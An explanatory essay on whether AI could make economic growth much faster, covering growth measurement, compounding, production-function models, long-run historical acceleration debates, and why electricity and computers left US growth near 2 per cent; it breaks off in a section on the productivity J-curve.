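# Could AI make the economy grow much faster? Precedent, models, and decisions by investors and governments

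## What does it mean for economic growth to accelerate?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Growth accelerates when its percentage rate rises and stays higher. The United States is a frontier economy, meaning it already uses the best available technology and so cannot grow by copying other countries. *AI and Our Economic Future*, by the growth economist Jones, reports that US growth has held at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years.

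Artificial intelligence has put that stability in question. Some economists and AI developers expect AI that can do most human work to raise growth to 10 or even 30 per cent a year, while others expect it to add a percentage point or two at most for decades. Much of this disagreement is about machines and economies, but some of it arises because people use "growth" to mean different things or don't notice how large a change a small-looking percentage represents.

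### Measuring output

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product, or GDP, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis defines as the value of the final goods and services a country produces. "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts but the flour the baker bought does not, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour. Nominal GDP values everything at current prices, so it rises with inflation even when nobody produces more. Real GDP removes the effect of inflation, and the growth rate is the percentage change in real GDP from one period to the next.

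GDP per person is GDP divided by population, and it comes closer than total GDP to what most people mean by living standards. Total output grows at roughly the growth rate of output per person plus the growth rate of the population. World output is growing at around 3 per cent a year, according to remarks by the head of the International Monetary Fund reported in October (Shalal and Wee, 2026, *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits*). A predicted growth rate may refer to the world or one country, and to total output or output per person. These distinctions hardly matter at 30 per cent a year, but they can account for the entire difference between a prediction of 2 per cent and one of 3 per cent.

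The BEA reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is the growth a full year would bring if the quarter's pace continued. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the American economy grew at a 4.3 per cent rate in the third quarter of 2026, which means that output rose by just over 1 per cent in those three months. One fast quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change, because the rate can vary widely within a year. It was 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 per cent in the fourth.

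GDP also excludes volunteer work, the care that stay-at-home parents give their children, sales of used goods, and purely financial trades such as buying shares, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Is GDP, and Why Is It Important?* A jump in an AI company's share price therefore adds nothing to GDP by itself. People may also gain from AI in ways that the statistics only partly measure, so welfare could improve faster than measured output. Nearly all the forecasts and thresholds in this debate concern measured output.

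### The arithmetic of compounding

Growth compounds because each year's percentage increase applies to the whole economy, including what earlier years added. An economy that starts at size Y₀ and grows at rate g reaches Y₀ × (1 + g)ᵗ after t years. It doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate when growth is low. At 7 per cent an economy doubles every decade, as Harford noted in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025).

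| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) | Size after 30 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 | 66 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,620 |

Few people have an intuition for the numbers in the lower right-hand corner of that table. Someone who predicts growth of 10 per cent a year may be picturing one very good year, but three decades at that rate would make the economy seventeen times its present size. For this reason, the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then converting that estimate into a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a great deal, but it corresponds to growth of only 4.7 per cent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 per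 cent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today.

Moll and Imas point out that growth would take time to reach its new rate, and the slower the early years are, the faster later years must be to reach the same level. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, the economy would have to grow by about 6 per cent a year over the next ten to double by year 15, and by about 25 per cent a year to increase tenfold.

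### A higher level or a faster rate

A new technology can make an economy larger without making it grow faster in the long run. If an invention lets every firm produce 10 per cent more, and firms take five years to adopt it, growth runs about two percentage points above normal for those five years and then returns to its earlier rate. The economy stays 10 per cent larger than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect, and they call a lasting rise in the growth rate a growth effect.

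*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects an almost pure level effect. It combines estimates of how much work generative AI can do, how much using it saves, and how quickly businesses adopt it. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and fades as firms run out of new uses, leaving growth permanently higher by less than 0.04 points. GDP is 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075 than it would have been without AI. For an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, a 3.7 per cent gain means reaching each level of income a little under two years early. Arnon leaves out any effect of AI on innovation, the starting point for many larger forecasts, so the projection by itself is not evidence against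 them.

If the growth rate rises permanently from 2 to 3 per cent, the economy will be about 10 per cent larger after ten years than it would have been, and 63 per cent larger after fifty, with the gap still widening. A lasting one-point rise in the growth rate therefore eventually adds more to GDP than any one-off gain in its level. At first, though, the two look alike. A few good years could be the start of permanently faster growth or a one-off gain as a new technology spreads, and an observer cannot tell which from GDP figures alone.

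### Where output comes from

To say why the rate might change, economists need an account of what produces output. The standard one is the production function, a formula for how much an economy can make with the inputs it has:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers, software), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of the theory, assumes that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, since a second Earth with the same workers and machines would presumably produce as much as the first. Doubling only one of them raises output by less. In a common textbook version, with F(K, L) = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by 26 per cent. If a country keeps adding machines but not workers, each new machine adds less output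 than the one before. Lasting growth in output per person then has to come from better technology, unless machines can do the workers' jobs.

Statisticians cannot observe A directly, so they infer its growth from the part of output growth that more capital and labour do not explain. This remainder is called total factor productivity (TFP) growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output of American private businesses outside farming rose 2.6 per cent in 2025. Capital input rose 2.7 per cent and labour input 1.1 per cent, for a combined increase of 1.7 per cent. That left TFP growth of 0.8 per cent (the figures do not subtract exactly because of rounding). Because TFP growth is a remainder, it includes the effects of better methods and new inventions as well as any errors in measuring the inputs.

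Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a different measure, though news reports often call it just "productivity". According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it grew 2.2 per cent in the same year, and 0.9 percentage points of that came from an increase in capital per hour worked. A country can raise output per hour for some years by buying more computers, even if TFP doesn't change.

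The production function also affects who receives the income. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek put capital's long-run share in the developed world at about a third, which leaves about two thirds for labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which covers only American businesses outside farming in this series, puts the labour share at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Growth theorists have long treated a steady growth rate and a roughly steady labour share as regularities of industrial economies. The revised version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), concludes that machines able to do all the work of production would very probably end both regularities at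 once.

### How easily machines replace workers

That conclusion depends on one number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers, σ is the percentage by which firms increase their use of machines relative to workers. For the bottom of the scale, Trammell and Korinek give the example of left and right shoes, which have an elasticity of zero because someone with one right shoe gains nothing from a hundred extra left ones. The elasticity is highest for inputs so alike that buyers take whichever is cheaper.

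The size of σ matters enormously when one input becomes abundant. Take a simple economy in which σ is constant and capital and labour each begin with half of income. Now multiply the capital stock by 100 and leave the workforce and technology as they were:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output multiplies by | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 9% |
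| Perfect substitutes | 50 | 1% |

If σ is 0.5, adding machines can never more than double output, because production still needs people and their number is fixed. Their scarcity also raises wages until they make up nearly all income. Similarly, households spent a far larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. If σ is above 1, output keeps growing as machines accumulate, and most of it goes to the machines' owners.

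Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is at most 1 today. The central question in their framework is whether AI will make machines a close enough substitute for people to raise σ above 1, and they use "transformative AI" only for AI that does. The term is more often used loosely, for AI that can do most paid work and has economic effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

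### Three kinds of acceleration

A modest acceleration would raise a frontier economy's growth from 2 per cent a year to perhaps 4 or 5 per cent. But Moll and Imas, who think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, call 4 to 5 per cent "already massive". No new technology in living memory has raised a frontier economy's growth that much for long.

Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it more precisely as world output in a given year exceeding 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from disaster. If world output fell from 100 to 70 and then rose to 95 in a year, it would have grown by 36 per cent but still be lower than before the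 crash. Using world output also excludes catch-up growth, which happens when a poorer country grows fast by adopting methods and machines already in use elsewhere.

Exponential growth has a constant rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth the rate keeps rising as the economy gets larger, however low it starts. Erdil and Besiroglu write this as dY/dt ∝ Yᶜ with c greater than 1, which means that the amount added to output each year rises more than in proportion to output. If c = 2 and the economy starts out growing at 2 per cent a year, it takes 25 years to double, by which time it is growing at 4 per cent. The next doubling takes twelve and a half years and the one after that just over six. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, output in the equation becomes infinite in year 50, a date that economists call a singularity.

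No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. Trammell and Korinek treat the equation as a benchmark that an economy might follow for a while, until land, energy or some other limit slows its growth. They also distinguish infinite output from a milder case, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date.

Explosive and hyperbolic growth can each occur without the other. An economy that grew at a steady 30 per cent a year would be explosive, but its growth would be exponential, not hyperbolic. The hyperbolic economy in the example would grow at 2 to 4 per cent a year for its first 25 years, and would pass the 30 per cent threshold only about four years before the equation broke down. A slow start is therefore consistent with a hyperbolic path but is not evidence for one, because an ordinary modest acceleration would look the same for decades.

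No frontier economy has sustained growth of even 10 per cent a year, so a pension fund buying thirty-year bonds or a finance ministry planning its debt has no similar episode to study. Both must rely on models that go beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge of their own. Waiting for evidence is also a decision, because the bonds and budgets chosen now will still be in force when that evidence is available.

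## Has the world economy ever sped up before?

Everyone in this debate agrees that world output has grown far faster over the past two centuries than in any earlier period. They disagree about whether growth had been speeding up for ten thousand years or jumped only once, around the Industrial Revolution. If it had been speeding up all along, another rise would continue an old pattern, whereas a single jump gives much less reason to expect a second.

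### The long record

Most long-run figures derive from *The World Economy* (2001), in which the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world population and income over two thousand years. The table below uses totals from the OECD, which published the book. The table's first two rows combine the changes in population and in income per person.

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Years to double at that rate |
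|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | under 0.02% | over 4,000 |
| 1000–1820 | about 0.2% | about 320 |
| 1820–1950 | 1.6% | 44 |
| 1950–1998 | 3.9% | 18 |

Growth varied within the periods these long averages cover. It was about 0.3 per cent a year from 1500 to 1820, and about 0.5 per cent from 1700 to 1820. It reached roughly 2 per cent in the late nineteenth century and averaged nearly 3 per cent over the twentieth.

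Before 1820, most of this growth came from rising population rather than rising income per person. The OECD estimates that income per person rose by about 50 per cent between 1000 and 1820, a period in which population quadrupled.

One argument that growth sped up greatly in the past requires no ancient data. Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who wrote *AI and Our Economic Future*) borrows it from the economist Lant Pritchett in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* People die below a certain level of income, and the average American income today is only about 100 times that level. If American incomes had always grown at 2 per cent a year, they would have been at the starvation threshold about 230 years ago, in the 1790s, and everyone before that would have been too poor to live. Income per person must therefore have grown at close to zero for most of history.

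### One accelerating curve

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020) writes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that they evidently chose the date as a joke. That date passed last month. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

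Still, the curve fitted the earlier centuries well, and *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offered an explanation. Its model combines two older ideas. Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until people are back at subsistence, so better technology eventually raises the population rather than living standards. Simon Kuznets argued that more people means more inventors. An idea, unlike a plough or a field, can also serve everyone at once, so one discovery can raise the productivity of the entire population.

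In Kremer's model output is Y = A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population and the amount of land is fixed. The exponent α is below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A / P^(1−α). If population always adjusts until that equals subsistence income, it grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Kremer's generous figure for 1−α, the share of output that goes to landowners, is one third, which means that a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people. Now suppose that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so that technology grows at a rate g × P. Together the two assumptions give:

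growth rate of population = g × P / (1 − α)

Doubling the population doubles the growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth, with c equal to 2 in the previous section's notation.

Kremer compared this with population estimates going back a million years. The population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year from AD 1 to 1600. Over most of the record, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population size.

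Rising seas also created a natural experiment when melting ice separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island around 10,000 BC. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and by 1500 the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of the two rankings matching at random is 1 in 120.

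Five regions are a small sample, though, and they differed in more than size. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's equation also fits the regions' ranking better than their population densities. With its parameters set to match the Old World, it implies about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500, compared with an estimate of 0.36.

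David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to total output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 with output of about $74 trillion. He fits an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to Y^B, where Y is output, with random shocks representing plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Any B above zero makes growth hyperbolic. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

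An example in Roodman's less technical account shows why growth speeds up when output is reinvested in everything that produces it. An economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each of the four rises by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling the labour, capital and skills triples output, and tripling the technology triples it again, to 36, a ninefold rise compared with fourfold in the first generation.

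In Roodman's model, projected forward from 2019, the median path of output reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson reports that growth in the same model first passes 30 per cent a year in 2043, with an 80 per cent range of 2034 to 2065. The probability in the model that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Such an extreme number is a reason to distrust the equation, because the calculation doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

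Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that this instability can push output down as well as up. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output shot up and then collapsed.

### A few separate jumps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read much the same record as a series of steps. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years with farming, from about 5000 BC, and every 6.3 years with industry. If a fourth period began and the speed-up were as large as before, output would double about every two weeks.

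This forecast rests on only two transitions, or three if, like Hanson, one counts the much earlier growth of animal brains. A version with four modes fits the data nearly as well, and it puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because it implies growth of 11.6 per cent a year, which the world economy has never come near. Hanson attributed the gap to a slow transition that would reach its midpoint around 2020, but world growth is now about 3 per cent, below its average for the second half of the twentieth century.

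The choice between a curve and steps matters less for the distant future than for the timing of the next acceleration. Davidson points out that anyone who believes in steps still has to explain why there were two and will never be a third. But a smooth curve gives a date for the next acceleration, however unreliable, while two past steps give almost no information about when another will come.

### Why the acceleration stopped

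Roodman tested his own curve by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while all four observations since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. The economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than a smooth curve predicts, and more slowly in recent decades.

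Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, has an explanation for the slow recent growth. In Kremer's model, more output leads to more people. That stopped being true in developed countries from about 1880, because families had fewer children as they became richer, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous, so it no longer enlarged the supply of inventors as it had before. More capital and better technology alone could not keep growth accelerating, because each improvement took more research than the last. Growth in income per person settled at a steady rate, as a growing number of researchers made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

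On this account, the failure of growth to accelerate after 1900 isn't evidence against Kremer's mechanism, because one step in the mechanism had stopped working. But that also means we can't simply extend the old curve to 2043. Population growth is likely to slow further this century, and Davidson expects growth in income per person to slow too unless something replaces population growth. Growth would accelerate again only if something else that output can buy, such as AI, took over population's former role.

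The dates fit less neatly than this summary suggests. According to Kremer's table, world population growth kept rising long after 1880, from about 0.8 per cent a year around 1900 to 2 per cent in the 1960s. Davidson's date works if most new technology came from the rich countries where birth rates fell first, which is plausible. Roodman's figures for the United States are harder to explain. Population growth there fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, with no matching fall in the growth of income per person. A rising share of people working in research could account for that, but the share cannot rise for ever. Davidson himself is only about 75 per cent confident that population growth ultimately sustained modern growth.

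### How much of the record is guesswork

The models in this section all depend on figures for periods when little economic data was collected. Broadberry writes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that even Maddison's estimates for the centuries before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation". For example, Maddison assumed that income in Canada, Australia and New Zealand was $400 a head in 1500, 1600 and 1700, according to a review of *The World Economy* on the economic history site EH.net.

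The main datasets also share sources. For the period before 1500, Maddison drew heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer used the same atlas. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of ancient output are mostly these population figures multiplied by an income near subsistence, so if the population series already fits the curve, an output series that also fits it adds little evidence.

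*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), by Ben Garfinkel, gives the fullest criticism. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined several other datasets, including archaeological ones that economists had apparently not used before, and most did not clearly show hyperbolic growth before modern times. He concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announced the latest revision of Maddison's data, likewise describes pockets of growth before 1820 and global acceleration only afterwards.

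A small error in one population estimate could erase the early acceleration. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so population growth rose from 0.037 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 per cent after it. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million, 50 per cent higher, growth slowed from 0.042 to 0.034 per cent a year.

Kremer anticipated part of this problem. He argued that the early figures may be wrong by a large proportion, but that growth was certainly tiny, so the errors are small in absolute terms. He also got similar results with three other sets of population estimates. These points support the claim that growth was once very slow and later became much faster, but they do less to show that it rose steadily in between, which Garfinkel questions.

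In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He thought this removed some of the evidence for a smooth acceleration but wasn't evidence against it. From 1500 onwards, where the data are better, growth rose over several centuries, and three fixed exponential rates describe that period badly. A model with separate modes also has more parameters to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano added that people take the step view seriously mainly because of a traditional belief in distinct revolutions, which is no better grounded than the numbers Garfinkel rejects.

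Christiano is right that throwing out bad data doesn't prove there was a jump. But the rise between 1500 and 1900 is also consistent with one slow transition, as Davidson concedes. That leaves a single well-documented acceleration, which shows that growth rates can change but is too little evidence to fit a law for how they change.

### From 3 per cent to 30

Davidson also made a simpler argument that doesn't depend on any particular model. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Since the growth rate has risen tenfold before, he saw no reason to rule out another tenfold rise.

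Jones, reviewing the report, agreed that growth had accelerated greatly but thought ratios were the wrong way to measure it. The ratio depends almost entirely on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows. Growth has risen a hundredfold if it began at 0.03 per cent but infinitely if it began at zero, and the same reasoning would then make an infinite growth rate plausible in future. The difference in percentage points hardly depends on the starting figure. Growth rose by about 3 points, and there is no historical precedent for a rise of anything like 27 points.

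In reply, Davidson granted that the ratio is sensitive and then imagined economists in 1600, who had seen growth rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. If they had reasoned as Jones does, they would have wrongly dismissed growth of 3 per cent as absurd. To keep the ratio from becoming arbitrary, Davidson would count only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output.

This is a fair answer to anyone who calls 30 per cent growth impossible. But it is weak evidence for 30 per cent growth, because the earlier of the two tenfold rises is based on the figures that Garfinkel showed to be guesses.

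Jones had two further worries. The first was how much new equipment such growth would require. At 30 per cent a year, income per person would grow roughly a thousandfold in 25 years, and nearly all of that would have to come from new kinds of equipment. Replacing horses with aeroplanes took airports, supply chains and new skills, and this change would be larger and much quicker. The second was that the owners of old equipment and the people trained to use it would try to block the new. Davidson replied that much early progress had gone into supporting a larger population, so it is better to say that ten years at 30 per cent would match the past century of technical progress. Jones accepted that point, and found a decade of such growth more believable than a permanent rate. He remained sceptical mainly because he expects the tasks that machines do badly to hold back the rest of the economy.

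### Three episodes of fast change

The British Industrial Revolution is a precedent for new technology permanently raising growth in a frontier economy, but hardly one for a rapid acceleration. Modern estimates put growth in British output per head at well under 1 per cent a year until about 1830. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam brought its gains only after 1830, because the first industries to use it made up a small part of the economy. Real wages stagnated for even longer, and began to keep pace with output per worker only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

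In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu offered East Asia's growth as a precedent for very high growth. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and China all had periods of double-digit growth, and China averaged close to 10 per cent a year for three decades after 1978. These cases bear on Jones's worry about adjustment because they show that a society can rebuild its cities, retrain its workers and replace most of its equipment at that pace for a generation.

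But this was catch-up growth, so firms could install machines that had already been invented and sell their exports to rich countries. Japan had earlier grown in a similar way and slowed as it approached the technological frontier. Davidson suggested in his exchange with Jones that AI might raise world output enormously just by raising everyone's consumption to that of people who are rich today. Jones answered that poor countries mostly fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would fix those problems. The Asian record shows how fast an economy can build, but the United States has no richer country to copy, so its growth also depends on how fast it can invent new technology, which that record doesn't measure.

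The closest precedent in an economy already at the technological frontier is American mobilisation for the Second World War. Real GDP grew by about 18 per cent in 1941, 19 per cent in 1942 and 17 per cent in 1943, according to annual figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, for a total of more than 60 per cent in three years. Car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft within months. The episode shows that a rich economy can physically change that quickly.

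Most of the increase came from using workers, factories and equipment that the Depression had left idle, from longer hours, and from people entering paid work for the first time, all gains that an economy can make only once. The government bought much of the output and rationed what households could have, so the real value of wartime production is hard to measure and its effect on living standards was smaller than the figures imply. Output fell by more than a tenth in 1946. Growth from AI would have to come from new capacity, year after year, and would need willing buyers rather than government war orders.

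No past episode combines the three things that forecasts of explosive growth require: a frontier economy, a double-digit growth rate, and a source of growth that does not run out within a few years. The largest lasting change on record in world output growth came around 1950, when the average rate rose from 1.6 to 3.9 per cent a year, partly because of post-war rebuilding and catch-up growth. A rise from 3 to 10 per cent within someone's working life would be three times as large as the one around 1950, and a rise from 3 to 30 per cent would be nearly twelve times as large.

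## Why did electricity and computers not raise the growth rate?

World output grew faster after 1950 than before, but income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 per cent a year since 1870, making Americans roughly twenty times as rich. Over that period they adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. None of these inventions raised the US growth rate much above 2 per cent, which is why many economists doubt that AI will make growth much faster.

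Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026) that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Anyone who had foreseen that increase in 1970 might well have predicted explosive economic growth. Jones still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

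The US growth rate did rise a little, from an average of 1.76 per cent a year between 1870 and 1929 to 2.23 per cent between 1929 and 2007. That half-point difference left Americans in 2007 about 43 per cent richer than they would have been at the earlier rate. If AI raised growth by the same amount, the increase would match the lower forecasts and leave growth far short of 10 per cent.

### Each improvement takes more research

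One explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests this by measuring research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. To count researchers, the paper divides research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries don't count as more research.

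Computer chips are the best-known example of falling research productivity in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen by about 95 per cent. The paper also found declines in farming, medicine and individual firms. In the American economy as a whole, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has been flat or falling since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has risen many times over.

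Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, describes the pattern with an equation, which in its simplest form is:

growth rate of technology = R / A^β

R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. To keep technology growing at the same percentage rate, R has to grow β times as fast as A, so a fixed number of researchers would be enough only if β were zero. From 1971 to 2010, the number of transistors on a chip rose about 700,000-fold while research rose 18-fold. Dividing the logarithm of 18 by the logarithm of 700,000 gives a β of about 0.2. Jones puts β at roughly 3 for the whole economy, and at 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

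Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Measured by the transistors each researcher adds to a chip, chip research has become tens of thousands of times more productive. The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole, because when β is above 1 even the absolute improvement per researcher shrinks. Economic growth is also itself a percentage, so the percentage measure is the relevant one for explaining why growth has not sped up.

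### Each push fades

The same equation shows why a great invention might raise growth only for a while. Suppose new scientific instruments double what researchers can do, and technology starts growing at 2 per cent a year instead of 1. Because A then rises faster, further improvements become difficult sooner, and growth drifts back towards 1 per cent. Jones calculates that half of the extra growth disappears within 14 years if β is 3, but in about two centuries if β is 0.2.

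Growth may have stayed at 2 per cent because each new technology arrived as the effect of the last was fading. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) suggested that an economy with only the steam engine or only electricity would soon have run into diminishing returns. On this view, AI may be the next big idea that keeps growth at 2 per cent for another fifty years.

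A technology can account for much of an economy's growth without raising the growth rate. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, credits information technology with more than half of US productivity growth since the late twentieth century (ITIF 2018). It also cites a study that attributes 30 per cent of the growth between 1899 and 1941 to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Growth might have been much slower without these inventions, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

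New inventions were not the only thing holding growth up. Jones (2022) divides the 2 per cent annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s roughly as follows:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More years of schooling | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in paid work, mainly because more women took jobs | 0.2 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
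| Better use of talent as discrimination declined | 0.3 |
| A growing population, and so more researchers | 0.3 |

Every source of growth except population growth has a limit. People cannot, for instance, spend more than their whole lives in school. When those sources run out, growth in this model falls to about 0.3 per cent a year. Jones calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and the split between the research share and population depends partly on an assumed value. He also thinks that talent from China and India, and more women in research, could delay the slowdown for a long time. But research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 per cent a year from 2003 to 2018.

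If this account is right, keeping growth at 2 per cent would eventually require a large contribution from AI, even though a graph of US income would continue along the same straight line.

### Forty years to electrify a factory

Another explanation is that the benefits were delayed. Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, which means that people use them across the whole economy, they keep improving, and they lead to further inventions. Firms usually have to reorganise before they gain much from such a technology.

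Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet around 1900 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats these figures from the economic historian Paul David, who used them in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

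A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, often on several floors. When owners first bought electric motors, many used each one to turn a shaft for a group of machines and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Firms could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others. But it rarely paid to scrap a steam-age factory that still worked, and electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only during the First World War.

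David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 per cent.

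The surge had causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. The surge was mainly in manufacturing, where TFP growth fell back to about 2 per cent a year between 1929 and 1937, a period that includes the Depression.

Computers followed a similar course. David and Wright report that in 1979 they provided only about half a per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. By 1990 that share had risen to nearly 14 per cent, yet TFP growth had sunk to historic lows. Economists called this the productivity paradox. Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessors, but slowed again in the 2000s.

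### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. If a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off production to redesign its operations around new software, it makes 10 per cent less with the same number of paid hours, so its measured productivity falls. The ten workers are building something valuable, but national accounts usually don't count a better way of working as investment, as they would a new machine. Once the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make more than before. The statistics then overstate productivity growth because they omit the investment that made the extra output possible.

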